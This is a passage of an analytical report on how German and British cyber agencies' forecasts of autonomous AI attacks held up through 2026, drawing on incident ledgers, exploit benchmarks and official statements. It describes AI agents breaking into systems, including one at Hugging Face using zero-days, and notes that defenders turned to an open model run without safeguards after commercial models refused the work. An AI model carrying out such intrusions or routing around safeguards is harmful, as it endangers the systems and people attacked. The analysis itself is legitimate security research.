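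The campaign that Zorz describes had a higher success rate, about half of its 19 known targets. But that is a small sample, and the investigators may have missed targets where the attack failed, in which case the true rate was lower.

The intrusion at Hugging Face is the best evidence that agents can also defeat a stronger defence. The technology company has its own security staff and AI-based monitoring, and the agents needed zero-days to get in. But the monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the staff contained it. They first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. They finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model on their own servers, in hours instead of the usual days.

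Google found that the autonomous tools gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces even when they succeeded, which helps careful defenders. The BSI had made a similar observation about automated snooping in April 2024.

None of these cases shows an agent that can break into any given system, so the strict reading still holds. But a criminal who spends $4 a site does not need such an agent. The hacker in the Reuters story could fail against more than 1,000 sites and still have more than 100 victims. To the owner of a small online store, that matters much more than whether an agent could get into a bank.

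### How common such attacks have become

A few cases cannot show how often agents attack by themselves. The fullest count is *AI Hacking Incidents*, a ledger that Miessler built and runs to find out how much attackers are really using AI. By 17 November 2026, it listed 289 reported attacks since the start of 2023.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
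| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026 (to 17 November) | 177 | 79 | 45% |

"Attack work" covers both semi-autonomous attacks and those that the AI ran on its own. Of the 289 attacks in the ledger, 67 were semi-autonomous, 25 (about 9%) were run by the AI on its own, and the remaining 197 were carried out by a person with the AI's help. Even in 2026, most reported attacks that involved AI were still the assisted kind that the BSI had described.

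Each entry also has a grade for the evidence that the attacker used AI at all. "Confirmed" means the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator said so and had evidence such as recovered prompts. "Strong" means a credible security firm or agency inferred it, for example from the style of the code. "Suspected" covers thin or second-hand evidence, including attackers' own boasts. Miessler's ledger has 146 confirmed cases, 110 strong and 33 suspected. Only 57 of the 289 cases, about a fifth, have reports from two or more independent publishers. Miessler writes that he has "definitely missed some and gotten some wrong".

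The ledger counts only published reports, a larger problem that the grades do not solve. Part of the rise from 27 to 177 may have come from companies looking harder for AI and publishing more about it. The share of attacks in which AI did attack work is a better guide than the total, because a general increase in reporting would not change it. But the share could also be too high, because journalists and security firms have more reason to write about an autonomous attack than about another AI-written phishing email, and noisy agents are easier to catch.

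The 2024 figure is also less informative than it looks because more than a third of that year's 27 entries are deepfake frauds and impersonations, such as a fake video call from a company's boss. These usually involved no break-in for an agent to carry out.

Other features of the ledger make the problem look smaller than it is. It omits attacks that nobody noticed or wrote up. It also counts each operation once, however many victims it had, so a campaign against 1,200 websites counts the same as one failed phone call with a cloned voice.

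## How official assessments changed from 2024 to 2026

The BSI describes the state of IT security in Germany in an annual report, the Lagebericht, which covers the twelve months to the end of June. In 2026 it also commented on AI several times between reports. In 2024 it described AI as helping attackers with parts of their work. By August 2026 it said that AI could exploit flaws by itself. Most of the change in its assessment came after April 2026.

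It is unclear whether the BSI published its promised update to the 2024 paper or commented on its forecast about autonomous agents. Its other statements are therefore the best guide to how much its views changed.

### The annual reports of 2024 and 2025

In the Lagebericht of November 2024, the BSI included a separate chapter on language models in the part about attack surfaces, meaning the systems an attacker could target. Most of the chapter covered weaknesses of the models themselves, such as invented answers and manipulated training data. Misuse by attackers took up less than a page, and the BSI wrote that the ways to misuse language models were similar to those of the year before.

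The BSI went slightly further on autonomy than it had in April. It wrote that malware attacks still required extensive expertise in principle, but that developers had already gotten individual methods of breaking into software to run autonomously. That fits the University of Illinois experiments, in which an agent exploited single flaws without guidance. It does not contradict the April forecast, because that forecast was about whole attacks.

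The remark about expertise also qualifies the BSI's earlier claim about entry barriers. AI may have lowered them, but the agency did not consider them low enough for a beginner to carry out a malware attack. The BSI did report that ransomware had become a mass business, but it attributed this to criminals who rent out finished ransomware. It added that the use of language models in attacks is hard to prove.

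The next Lagebericht appeared on 11 November 2025, according to *Lagebericht 2025 des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik*, the German government's answer to a parliamentary question. The BSI again rated the situation "tense" and found that the threat had stabilised at a high level, partly because police had almost shut down two large ransomware groups, LockBit and Alphv. The BSI's eight-page summary, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2025* (2025), does not mention AI. Security.Table's *BSI Report 2025* (2025) mentions a warning in the Lagebericht about AI "being used for manipulation", which presumably means deceiving people rather than breaking into networks.

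In slides from the same month, the BSI listed AI-assisted attacks among six threats in its outlook and concluded that AI was adding momentum to a situation that remained tense. This was vaguer than its April 2024 forecast. Timing partly explains why the BSI said so little about AI, since the reporting period ended on 30 June 2025, more than two months before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. But criminals had been using AI to write malware well before then, and the agency had promised to keep following the subject.

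### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every widely used operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and gave access to companies such as Apple, Amazon and Microsoft so that they could fix their software first, an arrangement it called Project Glasswing.

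Plattner expected "upheavals in dealing with security vulnerabilities" and said Mythos raised questions of national and European security, according to *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US*. Her agency had not been able to test the model and relied on conversations with its developers. She was talking about finding flaws, and the article contains no new judgement from her about agents that carry out whole attacks.

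An independent check of one part of Anthropic's claims followed in May. In Science Media Center Germany's *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit?* (2026), a press briefing transcript, Thorsten Holz described a test his team had built with two American universities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It consists of just over 900 tasks, some involving the Chrome browser and the Linux kernel. In each task, the model receives an input that crashes a program and has two hours to turn the crash into a working exploit. The browser and kernel tasks may take a person days or weeks.

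Mythos solved about 160 tasks (roughly 18%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 120 (13%). Older models solved none. The models did worse when the researchers switched on further protective mechanisms that a well-maintained system would have enabled.

Holz said Anthropic's announcement should be read with its marketing purpose in mind, since the company was preparing to go public. His test is better evidence, but it isn't fully independent, because Anthropic and OpenAI ran it on their own models and passed on the results. The test also gives the model a crash to start from, so it measures how well the model can exploit a flaw but not whether it would have found one. In May, the public evidence that models could find zero-days was still mostly Anthropic's word and the willingness of large software companies to take part in Glasswing. That changed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had used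 zero-days to break into Hugging Face.

### The warnings of June and August 2026

In late June 2026 the BSI published a security advisory about AI. Silicon Saxony's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Cybersecurity* (2026), a commentary by the lawyer Alexander Weidenhammer, quotes parts of it. The BSI now wrote that AI "significantly reduces" the effort, time and entry barriers for attacks, and that "previously viable defense assumptions" were under considerable pressure. It also said that people were finding more flaws, and that the time between a flaw's discovery and its possible exploitation was shrinking or, with zero-days, becoming negative.

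This is the clearest sign that the agency's view of entry barriers had changed since November 2024, when it still stressed how much expertise an attack took. There is less about autonomy in the advisory. The quoted passages concern the speed, scale and automation of attacks, with no claim that an agent can carry out an entire attack. famesystems' *AI Is Making Cyberattacks Faster and Cheaper* (2026) summarizes the advisory under the heading "From Phishing Tool to Autonomous Attack Engine", but famesystems is an IT company that sells security services, and the phrase is its own.

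The BSI's advice had hardly changed since April 2024. Weidenhammer notes that the recommended measures have become more urgent but none is new.

The BSI became more explicit on 3 August. The "joint warning" consisted of separate answers from the BSI and the domestic intelligence service, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, to questions from the newspaper Handelsblatt. In *Behörden warnen vor mehr KI-gestützten Cyberangriffen* (Knauth, 2026), a BSI spokesperson says that the leading models had shown great potential for finding flaws over the past year and could now themselves exploit the flaws they found. In April 2024 the BSI had not seen AI do this. The intelligence service said that AI was lowering entry barriers and helping to automate and scale every kind of cyber operation.

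The statements came two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The OECD's *German Authorities Warn of Increased AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) links the statements to recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident database. Knauth's article mentions neither company, so it is uncertain whether the incidents prompted the warning.

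The BSI still believed that few criminals could afford the computing power needed to use the strongest models, though cheaper hardware would probably lower this hurdle. Less than eight weeks later, one hacker began a campaign that broke into the websites of more than 100 companies at a cost of about $5,000. The campaign weakened the BSI's argument, because cost was no longer much of an obstacle to attacking poorly protected websites. However, the BSI was talking about the strongest models, and a costly model may still be necessary against a well-defended network.

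Holz's results suggest that strong models would also become easier to access. Anyone can download open models and run them without the developer's safeguards. Of the open models his team tried, only the Chinese model GLM produced working exploits. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7, but clearly worse than Mythos. Holz thought open models might reach a similar level within three to six months.

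In October, Plattner criticised the leading AI companies for a lax attitude to cybersecurity, as *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026) reports.

### The Lagebericht of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the BSI raised its rating of the IT security situation from "tense" to "tense to critical". The BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026) attributes the change to developments in AI and the growth of attacks that exploit software flaws. The table lists the main changes from the previous year and what the BSI wrote about AI's role in each.

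| Measure | Change | AI's part, according to the BSI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | From "tense" to "tense to critical" | One of two reasons |
| Vulnerable attack surface | Up 117% | A main cause, with connected household and office devices |
| Scans for vulnerable systems | Up 57% | Expected to speed up the trend |
| Exploitation attacks | Up 48% | Expected to speed up the trend |
| New malware variants spread by email | Down 20% | None given; attackers are moving to exploitation |

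The BSI blames "new AI-powered attack infrastructures" for the worse threat in general terms, but it does not say how many of the additional scans or attacks AI carried out. It says the move from email to exploitation began several years ago and that advanced AI "will significantly accelerate" it. Deutschlandfunk's *Nutzung von Künstlicher Intelligenz verschärft Gefahr durch Cyberangriffe* (2026) reported that misuse of AI had clearly increased the danger. That matches the BSI's rating, but the attack figures alone do not prove this claim.

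The previous year's figures are also a reason for caution. The BSI's honeypot, a decoy system that records attempts to break in, had already shown a 38% rise in exploitation attacks between July 2024 and June 2025. If that growth had continued, most of the later 48% rise would have happened without any new cause. Two years of growth at these rates roughly double the number of attacks, which is serious for defenders whatever the cause, but attempts against a decoy are not successful break-ins.

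The time attackers take to exploit a new flaw fits the AI explanation better. It now averages eight days, according to *Alltagsgeräte im Visier* (Knauth, 2026), while mailbox's *KI und Cybersecurity* (2026) puts it at almost two months a year earlier. The email provider attributes the fall to AI that finds flaws and supplies the code to exploit them. One would expect a sudden drop if writing exploits had become much easier, and Holz's test shows that it had. But mailbox sells secure communication, and the average could also have fallen because attackers concentrated on flaws that are easy to exploit.

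The BSI also introduced a Cyber Index, which combines attack surfaces, attacks and damage into one number and sets 2024 at 100. It averaged 170 over the reporting period, 50% more than the year before, and reached 238 in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic presented Mythos. The index is a poor measure of AI's effect, however. Higher ransom payments pushed it up noticeably, according to the BSI. The agency was also reporting about 75,400 infected systems a day to internet providers, up 89%, and most of them were Android devices such as cheap television boxes. Language models play no part in some of these infections, because the malware is already installed when the devices leave the factory.

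On autonomy, the BSI came close to withdrawing its 2024 position, though it did not mention that position. It described AI agents as a powerful component of attackers' infrastructure that finds flaws, develops exploits for them at the same time and combines several flaws into new routes of attack, which helps attackers enter a network and spread through it. Plattner said that the disruption from such agents had "set new standards". But the BSI did not describe AI as a complete attacker. It called agents a component, wrote that advanced AI scans for flaws and writes the matching code "almost fully automatically", and did not state that AI had carried out a whole intrusion alone.

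One reason may be timing. The figures in the BSI's *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026) cover 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, the year before the best-documented autonomous attacks. The next Lagebericht will be the first to include those attacks.

### The British assessments

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made similar forecasts, but with dates. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, it judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It expected AI to help unskilled criminals and contribute to ransomware, but expected more sophisticated uses to remain limited to attackers with good data, expertise and money.

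In May 2025 the NCSC published a longer-range forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The NCSC expected AI to shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation. It judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved.

The NCSC was closer than the BSI on how soon the threat would grow. Both agencies wrote in early 2024 that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks, but only the NCSC forecast a rise within two years. The BSI's later figures show a large rise in Germany. They don't establish that AI caused it, so they support the NCSC's forecast of a rise better than its explanation. The NCSC's expectation about the time to exploitation also looks accurate, given the eight days reported by the BSI.

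Neither agency forecast fully automated attacks well. The Hugging Face intrusion came 14 months after the NCSC's second assessment and well before 2027. The British forecast covered only "advanced" attacks, so the autumn attacks on weak websites don't contradict it, but it is hard to deny that the agents OpenAI was testing were advanced. The NCSC could raise the same objection about intent as the BSI, but its mistake is less excusable because it had seen 13 more months of progress when it made its forecast. The advantage of the NCSC's forecast was that it gave a date readers could check it against.

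### Whether there was a breakthrough

Plattner had made the BSI's 2024 assessment conditional on no significant breakthrough in AI in the near future. The best general measure of AI progress since then comes from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The figure was about one hour in March 2025.

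A 27-fold increase in 20 months means the horizon doubled about once every four months, or almost five times in total. METR puts the current pace at one doubling every 3.6 months. The comparison is not exact because the newer figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks. Most of the tasks are ordinary software work, and nobody is defending a system against the model while it works, so a model with a 27-hour horizon cannot necessarily carry out 27 hours of an intrusion. But long tasks require planning many steps and recovering from mistakes, abilities that the agents of early 2024 lacked when an attack went beyond a single flaw.

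The results on exploits are more relevant here. Models went from solving none of Holz's tasks to solving 160, an increase similar to the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in the Illinois experiments.

The BSI's assessment did not hold up, whether or not there was a breakthrough in AI. A breakthrough would have made its premise wrong. But Plattner had not defined the term, and the progress may have been steady improvement without one. METR's figures are compatible with that, since a quantity that doubles every few months becomes very large without any sudden step. In that case the premise held and an autonomous attack happened anyway, which is worse for the forecast because it failed under the conditions the BSI had set for it.

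The premise of the BSI's paper could be right only if "near future" meant about a year. By September 2025 Claude was doing most of the work in the espionage campaign, which GPT-4 had never come close to doing. A company that used the paper in 2024 to plan its next three years of defences would have relied on the premise for much too long.

### Whether the forecast was reasonable in April 2024

Although the BSI's forecast failed, the evidence available in April 2024 gave the agency good reason for doubt. On real software and live websites, even the best agent in the Illinois experiments usually failed unless it had a description of the flaw. The NCSC reached much the same conclusion a year later, when better models were available, which suggests that the BSI was not unusually careless. Because the BSI called the event only "unlikely", one failed forecast cannot show that it misjudged the odds.

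This is a good defence of the BSI's description of the models that existed in April 2024, but a weaker one of its assumption that there would be no breakthrough. GPT-4's lead over its predecessor was evidence that one new generation of models could change the assessment. That assumption can be useful for describing the present, but the BSI used it to reassure readers about the future. It could have published the same doubts about GPT-4, added that the next generation of models might overturn them, and set a date to review them.
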